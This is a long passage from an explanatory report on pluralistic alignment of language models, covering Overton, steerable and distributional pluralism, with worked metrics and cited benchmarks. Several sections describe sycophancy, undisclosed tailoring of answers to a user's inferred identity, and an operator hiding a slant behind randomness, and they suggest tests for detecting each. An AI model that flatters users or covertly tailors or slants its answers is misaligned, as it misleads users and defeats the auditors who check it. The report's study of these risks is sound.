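O_M is the set of views the model presents, and O_H is the set that people support. If a city's residents hold three positions on car-free streets and the assistant lists those three plus three invented ones, its coverage is 1 but its validity is 0.5. OvertonScore does not penalize invented views as long as the model still conveys the real ones. *PERSPECTRA* (2026), which introduces another pluralism benchmark, notes that valid perspectives are difficult to curate and that testers also have to balance coverage against coherence.

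### The same views with different emphasis

In principle, Overton pluralism fits well with consistency across users. The set of reasonable answers to a question doesn't depend on who asks it, so Marta and Viktor can receive the same list.

In practice, the list a model gives can change when the user states an opinion. Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, broke people's written responses to subjective questions into separate claims and checked how many of those claims a model's answer covered. Coverage fell systematically when the model was told what the user believed. Marta might therefore read fewer of the city's arguments if she mentions that she favours expansion. A tester can catch this sycophancy by asking the same question with and without the user's opinion and comparing coverage.

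Tailored emphasis is harder to detect. Suppose Marta's answer opens with 180 words on broad expansion, then spends 60 each on exemptions and keeping current access. Viktor's opens with 180 words on keeping current access, then spends 60 each on exemptions and expansion. Both answers contain all three positions, and if the holders of each position feel mostly represented, both have a coverage of 1. Yet Marta and Viktor could easily form different ideas of which position is strongest, especially if they stop reading after the first paragraph.

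The coverage formula doesn't capture the difference because it counts each viewpoint as either covered or not. The order of the views doesn't affect the score, and neither does extra space for a view once its group's average rating reaches 4. The ratings give some protection, since a group whose view got half a sentence would probably rate the answer below 4. But OvertonBench was not designed to compare the answers that different users get. Everyone who rated a model's answer to a question read the same text, so the scores don't measure how the model would answer someone it knew to be a conservative plumber.

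A test for tailored emphasis would have to compare the answers directly. One simple measure is the share of words each position receives. If w_k(i) is the share for position k when the user has identity i, the difference between two users is

D(i, i′) = ½ · Σ_k |w_k(i) − w_k(i′)|

This is the total variation distance, which Wu and Bodhwani describe as a common way to compare distributions of opinion. Marta's shares are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and Viktor's are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, so D = ½ · (0.4 + 0 + 0.4) = 0.4, which means that 40 percent of the text has moved from one position to another. The tester would also need to ask repeatedly as the same user to see how much the shares vary by chance.

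Word counts still wouldn't show differences in order and tone. "Residents point out that deliveries would suffer" and "some residents complain about deliveries" are about the same length but differ in tone. Human readers, or a model that doesn't know which user received which answer, would have to compare order and tone. Giving three views equal space and dividing it 50, 30 and 20 percent would both pass these tests, provided that everyone got the same split.

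Tailoring emphasis can serve a good purpose. Wu and Bodhwani note that a tool for deliberation may deliberately emphasize neglected perspectives. If these are perspectives that the city's public debate has neglected, every resident can get the same emphasis, which doesn't conflict with consistency. But if they are perspectives that the individual user has neglected, Marta would read the case for vans first and Viktor the case for bicycles. That might well improve their deliberation, but it is still identity tailoring because neither of them asked for it. The assistant could avoid this problem by offering everyone the strongest case against their own view and waiting for them to accept, so that the change follows from a stated request.

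The product around the model can also change the emphasis. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* warns that an unsuitable interface may reduce diverse output to a single voice. In the example above, a voice assistant that reads out only the first two sentences of a balanced answer would give Marta and Viktor one position each, even though the model had written all three.

### When people want a decision

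Many people who ask a contested question need to act on the answer. OvertonBench includes several everyday questions of this kind, such as whether to leave a job with a poor work–life balance, or how old a child should be before a parent lets them drink alcohol. Someone who asks what to do and gets a survey of opinion may reasonably feel that the assistant hasn't answered. The argument that the model shouldn't choose for the user is weaker when the user has asked for help choosing.

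High coverage doesn't show that an answer is useful in this situation. Participants in OvertonBench rated how well an answer represented their view, not whether it would help them decide. Fu and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade answers on several qualities, including helpfulness. Across all the qualities, the trained 8-billion-parameter model averaged 4.73 out of 5, and the same model with prompting alone averaged 4.37. But both sets of answers were attempts to survey views, and nobody with a decision to make graded them.

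A survey of views can be more helpful than a plain list of opinions if it explains which priorities support each one. Suppose Marta and Viktor have to vote yes or no on the street plan tomorrow. The assistant could tell them both that the plan makes most sense for someone who prioritizes clean air and safer cycling, that a person who depends on deliveries has reason to vote against it, and that the answer for someone with both concerns depends on whether the council has promised exemptions. Marta and Viktor would get the same text, which still covers the full range of views, and each could use their own priorities to decide how to vote.

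Such an answer takes longer to read than a recommendation, and it doesn't help people who don't know their priorities. It also can't work when the assistant has to act. If Marta tells the assistant to fill in the council's consultation form, it can tick only one box, so it has to ask her which of the three positions she supports.

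## The case for letting users steer the model

Marta has told the assistant which box to tick on the council's consultation form, but the form also asks for her reasons. She needs a paragraph that argues for broad expansion, and a survey of all three positions wouldn't give her one. Viktor is filling in the same form and needs a paragraph that argues for keeping current access. A steerable model can write either paragraph for whoever asks.

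### Reasons to let users choose

The central argument is that steering the model gives users more autonomy. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment of Large Language Models to Individuals*, argue that people who can adapt a model to their own values gain control over it and a sense of ownership. They admit that this benefit may seem surprising, since recommender systems and targeted advertising are reputed to undermine autonomy. The benefit depends largely on how the model adapts. Users have to think about a preference to type it in, but not when a system infers it from their messages, and Kirk and colleagues don't claim that users would endorse the result. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, add that most users have little influence over how these models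 are designed, and that personalisation gives them some agency.

Steering also helps people whose values differ from the model's default. Sorensen and colleagues argue that a model that can't be steered away from one outlook is of little use to people who don't share it. The default can come from very few people. According to *Personalisation within bounds* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023), five contractors supplied half of the human feedback for WebGPT, an early OpenAI system, and about 20 workers supplied 80 percent of the feedback for an early Anthropic assistant. When someone asked WebGPT what a wedding looks like, it favoured Western and American customs. A Hindu couple could tell a steerable model which tradition they follow.

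Many ordinary tasks also call for a single point of view. A speechwriter has to argue the speaker's case, and a student preparing for a debate needs an opponent who doesn't concede every point. A Catholic couple considering IVF may want to know what their Church teaches and why, which a summary of public opinion wouldn't tell them. Users don't have to share the perspective they ask for. Marta might rehearse for the council meeting against an imaginary delivery driver because she disagrees with him.

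### Four ways to steer a model

The simplest method is **prompting**, where the user or developer describes a perspective and tells the model to answer from it. In *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (Bućan, Sočec and colleagues, 2026), each description was a paragraph of 70 to 250 words addressed to the model, with phrases such as "You believe". Training can make a model better at following such descriptions. *Exploring Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Steerable Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) compared several ways of getting a model to reason in writing before it answers from a perspective. The best was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards the model when its final answer matches a known target.

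**Value profiles** are short descriptions, in ordinary language, of what a person cares about. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, created them in two steps. One language model read some of a person's past ratings, for example of moral questions or offensive comments, and wrote a profile. A second model saw only the profile and predicted the person's other ratings. To measure how much useful information the profile kept, the researchers compared prediction errors:

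Share kept = (L₀ − L_profile) / (L₀ − L_ratings)

L₀ is the average error when the second model has no information about the person, L_profile is the error when it has the profile, and L_ratings is the error when it has the original ratings. If these were 1.00, 0.85 and 0.80, the profile would have kept 0.15 / 0.20, or 75 percent, of the reduction in error that the ratings gave. The best profiles kept more than 70 percent in all four large datasets. They were usually more informative than demographic details, except in a survey of American political opinion, where party affiliation was highly predictive.

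The profiles also changed the predictions in ways that made sense. Given two profiles and two sets of predictions, another model matched them correctly 80 to 96 percent of the time, depending on the dataset (guessing would give 50 percent). But the predictions were ratings, so the experiment doesn't show that a model could write a good essay from a profile.

**Group preference optimisation** learns a group's views from a few examples. Zhao, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Group Preference Optimization*, added a small neural network to a language model and trained it on survey answers from many groups. At each step, they took one group and split its n data points at random into m context points and n − m targets. Each point paired a possible answer x with the share y of the group that chose it. The network learned to predict the targets from the context by maximising

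Σᵢ₌ₘ₊₁ⁿ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, x₁, …, xₘ, y₁, …, yₘ)

After training on many groups, the network could predict a new group's opinions from 15 or 20 examples without more training. A developer can then use its predictions to choose among candidate answers. The predictions were 7.1 percent closer to real opinion than the best alternative's for American demographic groups, and 8.4 percent closer for countries. The two language models are now old, and the test used only multiple-choice questions.

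**Personalised reward models** adapt preference-based training to one person or group. An answer gets a score r_u(x, y) that depends on the user u, instead of one score r(x, y) for everyone. The system can write several answers and show the one with the highest score. Zhao and colleagues trained a separate reward model for each group as a comparison, and these models did worse than fine-tuning the language model on the same few examples, perhaps because they overfitted. A reward model trained on one user's ratings also learns whatever that user rewards, so if Viktor gives high ratings to answers that agree with him, it will score agreement highly.

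### Movement and fidelity

Prompts can greatly change the answers current models give. Bućan and colleagues gave seven models 12 political personas and a neutral baseline, and collected 63,700 answers to a political questionnaire. The persona explained 88 percent of the variation in economic position and 93 percent on social questions, while differences between models explained less than 3 percent. These figures are high partly because the researchers designed the personas to cover a wide range of views. Still, they would have been lower if a model had refused to play some of the roles.

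Steering can change a model's answers a lot without making them more faithful to the chosen perspective, and Wu and Bodhwani stress that steerable pluralism requires that fidelity. Suppose that 10 percent of a city's conservatives want broad expansion of car-free streets, 30 percent want exemptions and 60 percent want no change. By default, the model gives these answers 50, 30 and 20 percent of the time. When told to answer as a conservative, it always says "no change". The total variation distance between its old and new answers is large, at 0.8, but its distance from actual conservatives is 0.4 both before and after the instruction. The model has gone from understating their opposition to overstating it by the same amount.

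Experiments with simulated survey respondents show this kind of caricature. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, Bang, Kim and Min (2026) gave models the demographic and political profiles of real Americans and compared the models' answers with survey data. The models' opinions on unrelated issues were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as people's, and party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation. GPT-6.1-Sol was the most extreme, though the researchers tested it on only one survey. Within each party, its answers had less than half the spread of real ones.

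Bućan and colleagues also found that when a prompt combined left-wing economics with traditional social values, or right-wing economics with progressive ones, models tended to drift back toward the usual pairings. So a Catholic who wants generous welfare and opposes abortion might get a poor imitation of their views. Stronger wording doesn't reliably help, since five of the seven models gave less left-wing economic answers when playing a revolutionary leftist than when playing the next most radical persona.

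Models may also misjudge how people with a given perspective respond to arguments. *Before You Poll with LLMs* (Wali and Tayyab, 2026) uses data from America in One Room, a 2019 event where 526 voters read balanced briefings and discussed policy. The researchers gave models the participants' profiles and the same briefings. This table shows the average change, on a scale from 0 to 10, in agreement with mostly negative statements about the other party's supporters.

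| Respondents | Change in hostility |
|---|---|
| Human participants | −0.21 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −1.04 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.36 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.42 |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.02 |

The comparison is imperfect because the people also talked to one another, although Wali and Tayyab got similar results when they simulated discussion. Some of the models' movement had nothing to do with the arguments, since hostility fell by 0.75 for both GPT-5.1 and Gemini even when the briefings were articles about pasta, gardening and chess. Someone who rehearses a debate against such a model may hear plausible opening positions but get a false idea of which arguments would change an opponent's mind.

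More detail about a person can help a model simulate their opinions. Bang and colleagues gave each simulated person a level of interest in politics, a set of values and some disagreements with their own party. At the same level of reliability, this method reproduced the pattern of human opinions better than the alternatives they tested, though still imperfectly. Users who want a faithful answer should probably describe their values instead of naming a group.

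### Stated requests and inferred identities

Kirk and colleagues describe a personalised model as one that predicts each word w_t from the preceding words and the user, p(w_t | w_<t, U). U can include both what the user requested and what the system inferred about them. Consistency across users depends on separating the two, because only the request should change the substance of an answer.

Steering on request is consistent in that anyone who asks for the strongest conservative case against car-free streets should get the same one. It also avoids the main objections to tailoring answers without telling users. A user who asks for that case won't mistake it for an impartial assessment, and can also ask for the other side. A journalist can check the answer by making the same request.

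Inference offers none of these safeguards, and it can rely on very little evidence. *Personalisation within bounds* describes a system that took "I miss my mum" as a sign that the speaker values benevolence. Inference does save users effort, and Kirk and colleagues worry that minorities may have to do more work than others to adapt a model whose defaults don't suit them. But a setting the user chooses once would remove most of that work without guessing.

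An inferred profile can become a stated request if the user reads, corrects and approves it. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues suggest letting people edit their value profiles, and think it may be even better for people to create their own. Approval counts for little as a request if the user clicks "OK" on a long profile without reading it. Bućan and colleagues point out that when software builds a profile from someone's history and then optimises it automatically, nobody has explicitly written the resulting position.

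### Three hard cases

Suppose a user opens the settings and types "answer as a Catholic would". This is a stated request that carries over to later conversations, and anyone who chooses the same setting should get the same answers. But the instruction could mean Church teaching or the opinions of ordinary Catholics, which differ on contraception, for example. Sorensen and colleagues note that an ethical framework may allow only one faithful answer, whereas members of a group may still disagree. Suppose two users, Marta and Viktor, choose this setting, and the assistant gives Marta a progressive Catholic's answer and Viktor a traditionalist's because of what it remembers about them. It would then be tailoring its answers to their inferred identities, which neither of them requested. It should use the same interpretation for both or ask which one they mean. It should also mention the setting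 when it affects an answer, since a user may have forgotten a choice made a year ago.

A passing remark differs from a request to steer the answer. If Viktor writes, "I'm pretty conservative, and my van's in the garage this week. Should the city expand car-free streets?", he hasn't asked for a conservative answer. A useful test is to delete the remark and see whether the task changes. Here it doesn't, so the remark shouldn't change the substance of the answer. If he had written, "I'm speaking to my local conservative association. How should I present the plan?", deleting the mention of the association would change the task.

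The hardest case is a user who asks, "What should someone like me think?" Marta and Viktor can type the same words, but each is asking the assistant to take their own identity into account. Doing so isn't identity tailoring, because they requested it. Yet if their answers differ in substance, the assistant has treated the same explicit request differently, which violates consistency across users.

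One solution is for the assistant to state what it takes "someone like me" to mean. It could tell Viktor, "I'm assuming you mean a self-employed plumber who needs a van and usually votes conservative." He can correct the description, and anyone else can type the request with that description in it and get the same answer. The word "should" is also a problem, because what most conservative plumbers think doesn't settle what Viktor ought to think. The assistant would do better to ask how he weighs access for vans against cleaner air, and then explain what follows from his priorities.

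### Limits on steering

Even explicit user requests need limits. Kirk and colleagues propose three levels of control. The law sets the outer bounds by prohibiting, for example, incitement to genocide. Companies set their own bounds within the law. One might allow far-left and far-right perspectives, while another permits only views near the political centre. Users choose freely within the company's bounds, and nobody can override a limit set at a higher level. Kirk and colleagues treat the company's bounds as a trade-off between individual freedom and social stability, and don't say exactly where those bounds should lie.

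A bound can also require the model to do something. *Personalisation within bounds* describes a possible requirement that even a personalised model present several viewpoints on a contentious topic, such as whether to legalise cannabis. Applied strictly, this would prevent Marta from getting a one-sided paragraph for her form. A milder rule would let the assistant write the paragraph and add a note outside it saying that it argues only one side.

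### Fixed facts and steerable values

Letting users choose a perspective can entrench factual mistakes. Someone who always asks for answers from a vaccine sceptic's point of view may never see the evidence against their beliefs, and asking for false claims doesn't make them true. Kirk and colleagues warn that personalised models could reinforce users' biases.

The usual reply is that facts should stay fixed while values vary. In one example from Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, the question was whether choosing not to get a vaccine is moral. With a profile that stressed individual liberty, the model put a 92 percent probability on the answer "moral". With one that stressed the collective good, it put 94 percent on "immoral". Both answers are compatible with the same facts about how well the vaccine works and how often it causes harm. If f is a factual claim that the model presents as true,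 the rule for any two permitted perspectives a and a′ is

P(f | q, a) = P(f | q, a′)

Models may not follow this rule unless developers train them to. *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?* (2026), a study of political personas, cites a finding by Dash and colleagues that such personas judge evidence by how well it fits their assigned identity. Bućan and colleagues cite research by Chang and colleagues in which steering one feature of a model's behaviour also changed others that nobody had asked to change.

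The rule is also hard to apply, because a perspective affects which facts seem relevant. An environmentalist would mention air pollution and a shopkeeper would mention delivery costs, and either set of true statements could mislead a reader. Applied strictly, the equation would require both answers to contain the same facts, which would make steering nearly pointless. A workable compromise is to include the same few core facts in every answer when the user wants to decide what to believe. For the street plan, these might cover the expected effects on pollution, road deaths and delivery times.

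Some of those effects will be uncertain. If studies disagree about how much trade the shops would lose, the model can reasonably lean toward the higher estimates when answering the shopkeeper and toward the lower ones when answering the environmentalist, provided that it gives both the full range. Sorensen and colleagues' distinction between correct and reasonable answers suggests a limit on how far the model may lean, but their definition allows an answer to count as reasonable just because it is popular. On questions of fact, that would let in popular errors, so the evidence alone must determine which answers are reasonable.

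Some perspectives also consist partly of factual claims. A young-Earth creationist account of the Earth's age, for example, can't be made scientifically accurate and still be creationist. The assistant can attribute the claim by writing "young-Earth creationists believe that the Earth is several thousand years old", which is true. Attribution works well for someone who wants to understand a belief, but it would spoil a novelist's dialogue or a debate rehearsal, where the speaker has to assert the claim. In those cases the correction has to come outside the performance, such as in a note after the rehearsal.

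## The case for matching the spread of public opinion

Most people who ask whether the city should expand car-free streets don't name a perspective. If the assistant still recommends a policy, it needs some other basis for choosing one. A distributionally pluralistic model chooses with probabilities that match public opinion, which in this city is split 50, 30 and 20 percent.

### From simulated surveys to advice

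Researchers mainly want this property for simulation. Sorensen and colleagues call it crucial for any model that stands in for a population, such as one used to test a questionnaire on simulated respondents. Suppose the council tests its consultation form on 1,000 simulated residents. If the model always gives the most popular answer, all 1,000 ask for broad expansion, and the council learns nothing about how the other half of the city would use the form. A model that matches the spread of opinion produces about 200 residents who want no change.

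Minority views also appear in proportion to their support, so no one has to decide how large a minority must be to be included. A view held by 1 percent of residents appears in about one answer in a hundred, whereas an Overton window with a 5 percent threshold would exclude it.

The best argument for using this method in advice is that it limits the assistant's total influence. Suppose that half the city supports broad expansion, and that 10 percent of people who hear a recommendation they disagree with adopt it. If the assistant recommends broad expansion to everyone, support rises from 50 to 55 percent.

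Now suppose the assistant picks each recommendation at random, with probability equal to the share of residents who hold that view. Let p_j and p_k be the shares who hold views j and k, and let c be the share of residents who adopt a different view when they hear it. The share of residents who move from j to k is c · p_j · p_k, because p_j of them start with view j and p_k of those hear view k. The share who move from k to j is c · p_k · p_j, so the two flows are equal. The assistant changes many minds but leaves the overall division of opinion unchanged. A sycophantic assistant would also leave it unchanged, but only because nobody would hear an opposing view, whereas with random recommendations 62 percent of residents hear a view other than their own.

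This result assumes that all recommendations are equally persuasive and that the assistant's users resemble the reference population. If a share u_k of users hold view k, their support for it changes by c · (p_k − u_k), so the assistant moves its users' views toward those of the reference population. Matching an old survey would therefore slow changes in public opinion. If support for expansion has risen from 50 to 60 percent since the survey, the assistant lowers it by 0.1 · (0.6 − 0.5), or one percentage point.

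The choice of population matters for the same reason. Sorensen and colleagues ask whose opinions a general assistant such as ChatGPT should match, but do not answer the question. Even for a street plan, matching the opinions of the city's residents would give a different target from matching those of the commuters who drive in.

### Random dictatorship

Voting theorists have studied a similar procedure, called random dictatorship. All voters rank the options, an official draws one ballot at random, and the first choice on that ballot wins. Each option's chance of winning equals its share of first choices, as in a distributionally pluralistic model.

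Under this procedure, nobody can gain by lying. Viktor's ballot matters only if the official draws it, and then he gets whatever he ranked first. In an ordinary election, he might decide that "no change" can't win and vote for exemptions instead. Few other procedures remove this incentive. Suppose there are at least three options, voters can't express indifference, and an option never wins if everyone prefers some other option to it. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, proved that every voting scheme that then gives nobody a reason to lie must pick one voter, possibly by chance, and adopt that voter's first choice. If all voters are to have equal influence, the only such scheme is drawing a ballot from the hat. *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015) shows that the combination of efficiency and honesty fails when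 voters may be indifferent between options.

If an assistant used a survey of first choices to set its odds of recommending each option, respondents who wanted to influence its recommendations would also have no reason to misstate their views.

But Gibbard called such schemes "grossly defective" as a way of making community decisions. The city would have a one-in-five chance of adopting a policy that four-fifths of residents didn't choose. The lottery can also be worse for everybody than a compromise. Suppose all residents value their first choice at 1 and their last at 0, and everyone who prefers another policy values exemptions at 0.8. The lottery is worth 0.5 · 1 + 0.3 · 0.8 = 0.74 to Marta and 0.2 · 1 + 0.3 · 0.8 = 0.44 to Viktor. Both would rather have exemptions for certain, and so would the people who ranked exemptions first.

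The comparison with voting is imperfect because a city adopts one policy, whereas an assistant answers thousands of people. Across all those answers, the recommendations come close to the shares of public opinion, so chance has little effect on the overall mix. But each user gets only one randomly chosen recommendation, which may leave out a compromise that everyone could accept.

### Measuring the match

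To check whether a model matches public opinion, testers need questions that large samples of people have already answered. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) describes two widely used collections. OpinionQA takes its questions from the Pew Research Center's surveys of Americans, on subjects including science, politics and personal relationships. GlobalOpinionQA combines the World Values Survey with Pew's Global Attitudes Survey and covers many countries. The questions are multiple choice, so a tester can work out how likely a model is to choose each option and compare these probabilities with the survey percentages.

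Total variation distance is one way to make the comparison. Another is the **Jensen–Shannon divergence**, which compares two distributions P and Q with their average, M = ½(P + Q):

JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P(y) log₂(P(y) / M(y)) + ½ Σ Q(y) log₂(Q(y) / M(y))

The Jensen–Shannon divergence ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no answer in common. If a model always recommends broad expansion, the average of its distribution and the city's is 75, 15 and 10 percent. The first sum is then 0.208 and the second 0.415, and the divergence is their average, 0.31. Some researchers instead report the square root, called the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0.56 here.

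The **Wasserstein distance** also accounts for how far apart the answers are. It is the smallest total movement that would turn one distribution into the other. On a scale where no change is 0, exemptions are 1 and broad expansion is 2, turning the city's distribution into that of a model that always recommends expansion requires moving 30 percent of the answers one step and 20 percent two steps, so the distance is 0.3 · 1 + 0.2 · 2 = 0.7.

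This table compares three imaginary models with the city's opinions.

| Share of answers recommending expansion, exemptions and no change | Total variation | Jensen–Shannon divergence | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100%, 0%, 0% | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.70 |
| 50%, 50%, 0% | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| 70%, 30%, 0% | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.40 |

The models in the last two rows never recommend keeping current access. One gives that fifth of the answers to the nearest alternative, and the other gives it to the opposite extreme. Only the Wasserstein distance is clearly larger for the second error. None of the three measures shows directly that Viktor's view has disappeared, so Wu and Bodhwani recommend separately checking that less common but credible answers keep some probability.

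### How alignment training narrowed the spread

In the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text, which encourages it to match the spread of views in that text. The usual penalty for a wrong prediction is the cross-entropy, −Σ P(y) log₂ Q(y), where P is how often each continuation occurs and Q is the model's probability for it. If writers favour the three street policies 50, 30 and 20 percent of the time, a model with exactly those probabilities has an average penalty of 1.49, while a model that puts 90 percent on expansion and 5 percent on each alternative has a penalty of 2.24. However, the model is matching the views of the people who wrote the training text, who may differ from the public.

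Later training to make models helpful and safe doesn't have this property. In 2024, Sorensen and colleagues compared several models before and after this training. On GlobalOpinionQA, the Jensen–Shannon distance from American opinion rose from 0.36 to 0.52 for Gemma 7B and from 0.37 to 0.53 for Llama 2 13B, but only from 0.40 to 0.42 for GPT-3. After this training, the models also spread their probability less widely over the options.

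A multiple-choice test can't show whether a model has started to give several views in one answer. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, instead collected free-form answers. They put 434 short controversial questions to a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, before and after alignment training, and collected five answers to each question. To measure how similar two answers were, they divided the number of distinct word stems that appeared in both by the number that appeared in either. The average similarity rose from 0.17 to 0.36 after training. But the original model mostly answered yes or no, while the trained one much more often presented both sides, and the average answer grew from 37 to 412 words.

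Lake and colleagues concluded that training had moved the model from distributional toward Overton pluralism. They found little sign that training had suppressed useful information, since what the new answers left out tended to come from unhelpful old ones. GPT-4 did most of the grading, so the result depends partly on how well it graded. Still, a narrower spread of answers matters less if each answer contains more views.

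Recent models still understate how much people differ. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) asked 20 models to predict people's answers to personality questions and their choices in economic games. For six leading general-purpose models, the standard deviation of the predictions was 0.53 to 0.70 times that of people's actual responses. Claude Opus 5 had the lowest ratio and Gemini 3.1 Pro the highest. Centaur, a model fine-tuned on psychology experiments, reached 0.93. These tasks don't involve political opinions, where the ratios could be different.

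### Attempts to restore the spread

Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) developed a training method for this purpose in *Spectrum Tuning*. They gathered more than 90 tasks with many valid answers, including opinion surveys, individual preferences and random draws from known distributions. Each training example usually begins with a description of the task, followed by several answers in random order. Training scores the model only on its predictions of the answers. The model predicts the first answer from the description alone, so it scores best when its probabilities match the distribution of real answers. For later answers, it can also use the earlier ones, which may show, for example, that a respondent tends to be conservative.

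The researchers tested the method on three small open models and on data sources left out of training. These are the Jensen–Shannon divergences from human opinion on GlobalOpinionQA (lower is better).

| Model | Before later training | Standard instruction tuning | Spectrum Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.094 | 0.270 | 0.077 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.088 | 0.274 | 0.090 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.108 | 0.163 | 0.091 |

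Across seven datasets and three models, Spectrum Tuning matched the target distributions better than the original model in 10 of 21 comparisons, equally well in 10 and worse in one. Most of its advantage over standard tuning therefore comes from not making the match worse, as standard tuning does. Spectrum-tuned models also put over 90 percent of their probability on valid answers, compared with about 50 percent for the original models.

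The tuned models generally did worse than standard ones on ordinary tests of ability. Sorensen, Newman and colleagues say there may be a fundamental trade-off between performing well in chat and giving a faithful spread of answers, in which case developers might need a separate model for each.

Huang and colleagues also fine-tuned two open models on about 649,000 examples of human behaviour. This improved the models' match with the spread of human answers by 46 to 63 percent, but their predictions for individuals by only 4 to 12 percent.

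### The cost of randomness

Even if the answers match the spread of public opinion perfectly, individual users get inconsistent recommendations. Marta and Viktor get different recommendations 62 percent of the time, as does a single user who asks twice. If p_k is the share of answers that recommend policy k, the chance of getting the same recommendation n times in a row is Σ p_k^n. For three tries, this is 0.5³ + 0.3³ + 0.2³ = 0.16.

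| Number of tries | Chance that all the recommendations agree | Chance that "no change" comes up at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38% | 36% |
| 3 | 16% | 49% |
| 5 | 3% | 67% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 89% |

The last column shows how users could get the answer they already favor from the lottery by asking repeatedly. If Viktor keeps asking until he hears "no change," he will probably need no more than four tries. If many people did this, the recommendations they ended up with would reflect what they already believed, and the argument about balanced influence would fail.

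It isn't clear how people would react to answers that change between tries. Viktor might realise the question is open, or he might decide the assistant is unreliable and ignore it. Meister and colleagues, Lake and colleagues, and Huang and colleagues all studied the models' output, not how users respond when it varies. Sorensen and colleagues accept that randomness is unsuitable where developers need tight control over a model's behaviour, as in customer support.

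An operator could avoid the changes by making one draw for each user and keeping to it. Viktor would then get the same answer every time, but he would find it even harder to tell chance from tailoring. Suppose his first answer is "no change." He would get that answer 20 percent of the time in a fair lottery and every time if the assistant were fitting its answers to his politics, so it should make him somewhat suspicious, but it is not proof. If the assistant made a new draw for each answer, he could ask twice more, and three "no change" answers in a row would come up by chance less than 1 percent of the time. With a fixed draw, he would hear "no change" again in either case, so asking again would not help him.

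The same uncertainty could help an operator hide a slant. If an operator raised the share of answers that recommend expansion from 50 to 60 percent, no individual answer would look wrong, and the operator could blame any suspicious example on chance. An auditor who accepted a 5 percent risk of a false alarm would need about 190 answers to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the change. For a rise from 50 to 52 percent, the auditor would need about 4,900, yet that rise would produce 20,000 more recommendations for expansion in every million answers. An operator could make detection even harder by changing the odds only for certain users, or only in the week before a vote. If an assistant is supposed to give everyone the same answer, a single clear difference between two users' answers is enough to raise the question of whether it is slanted.

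Publishing the target shares would at least let auditors know what to test, but it wouldn't help Viktor, who sees only his own answer.

### Reporting the shares instead

The assistant could put the whole distribution of opinion in every answer. It could tell both Marta and Viktor what share of residents favoured each policy in a recent survey, and then give the main reasons for each view. They would get the same figures and reasons every time they asked. Viktor would learn that he is in the minority, and Marta would learn that half the city disagrees with her. A journalist could check the figures against the survey after reading one answer.

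Reporting also deals better with views that are popular but false or harmful. Sorensen and colleagues point out that a distributionally pluralistic model gives common opinions more often even when they are harmful, unless developers filter them out. Suppose 10 percent of a population believes that a safe vaccine is dangerous. A model that samples from public opinion will give this belief as its own answer one time in ten, whereas a model that reports opinion can state that 10 percent of people hold it and that the evidence is against them.

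Survey percentages could still influence users, since some may treat the most popular view as the best one. The assistant would then push users slightly toward the majority view, which random recommendations in proportion to public opinion would not do. It could reduce this risk by explaining the reasons for each view before giving the figures, and by saying that popularity doesn't settle the question. A separate issue is whether the assistant should weight views by public opinion at all, rather than by the weight they have in reliable sources.

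To report the spread of opinion, an assistant needs accurate figures, which it has to estimate for the many questions no survey covers. Meister and colleagues compared three ways of getting a distribution of opinion from a model told which group to represent. The first uses the model's probabilities for each option, which determine what a user would see after asking once. The second has the model write out 30 simulated answers in sequence. The third has the model state the percentages.

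Stating the percentages worked best for all five models in the main comparison. GPT-4's average total variation distance from the survey results was 0.229 when it stated the percentages, 0.278 when it wrote a sequence and 0.550 when the researchers used its probabilities. Giving every option the same probability would have scored 0.363. An adjustment that flattens the probabilities reduced GPT-4's 0.550 to 0.273, but it barely helped Llama 3 70B. Even in a simple test where the researchers told the model how often a biased coin came up heads, the model could repeat the figure accurately, but its own probabilities for heads and tails were far off.

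Newer models show a similar pattern. Huang and colleagues had models predict answers to personality questions from people's demographic details. Claude Opus 5's Wasserstein distance from the human answers was 0.73 when it simulated respondents and 0.36 when it stated the distribution. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the distances were 0.88 and 0.39. Random variation in the human sample accounts for about 0.26, so the stated distributions were fairly close to the best possible result. But Claude Opus 5 did worse by stating the distribution when it predicted people's ages from their personalities.

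GPT-4's error of 0.229 is still large for an assistant that gives people figures about public opinion. With an error of about that size, it could report the city's 50, 30 and 20 percent as 73, 20 and 7. On the two datasets where Meister and colleagues also asked people to guess the distributions, GPT-4's error was 0.204 and the human guessers' was 0.250. Human guesses are a weak standard, because people are known to misjudge the views of their political opponents. Showing a model the results of five similar survey questions made its estimates more accurate in almost every case.

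An assistant should therefore quote a real survey where it can, with the date and population, and label anything else as an estimate. If it finds no local poll on the street plan but several from comparable cities, it could give those results instead of a precise figure for this city.

Simulations still need individual answers. Meister and colleagues suggest that researchers ask the model for the percentages, then use separate software to draw individual answers at random. The council could test its form on 1,000 simulated residents this way, while Marta and Viktor both read the percentages directly.

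## Who decides which views count: Wikipedia's rules as a template

An assistant that reports survey results to Marta and Viktor uses popularity to decide how much attention each view gets. Overton pluralism also needs a rule, because somebody has to decide which views to include and how much space to give each. Wikipedia's volunteer editors have worked on the same problem since 2001. Their rule gives each view space according to its prominence in reliable sources, regardless of public opinion.

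### The neutral point of view

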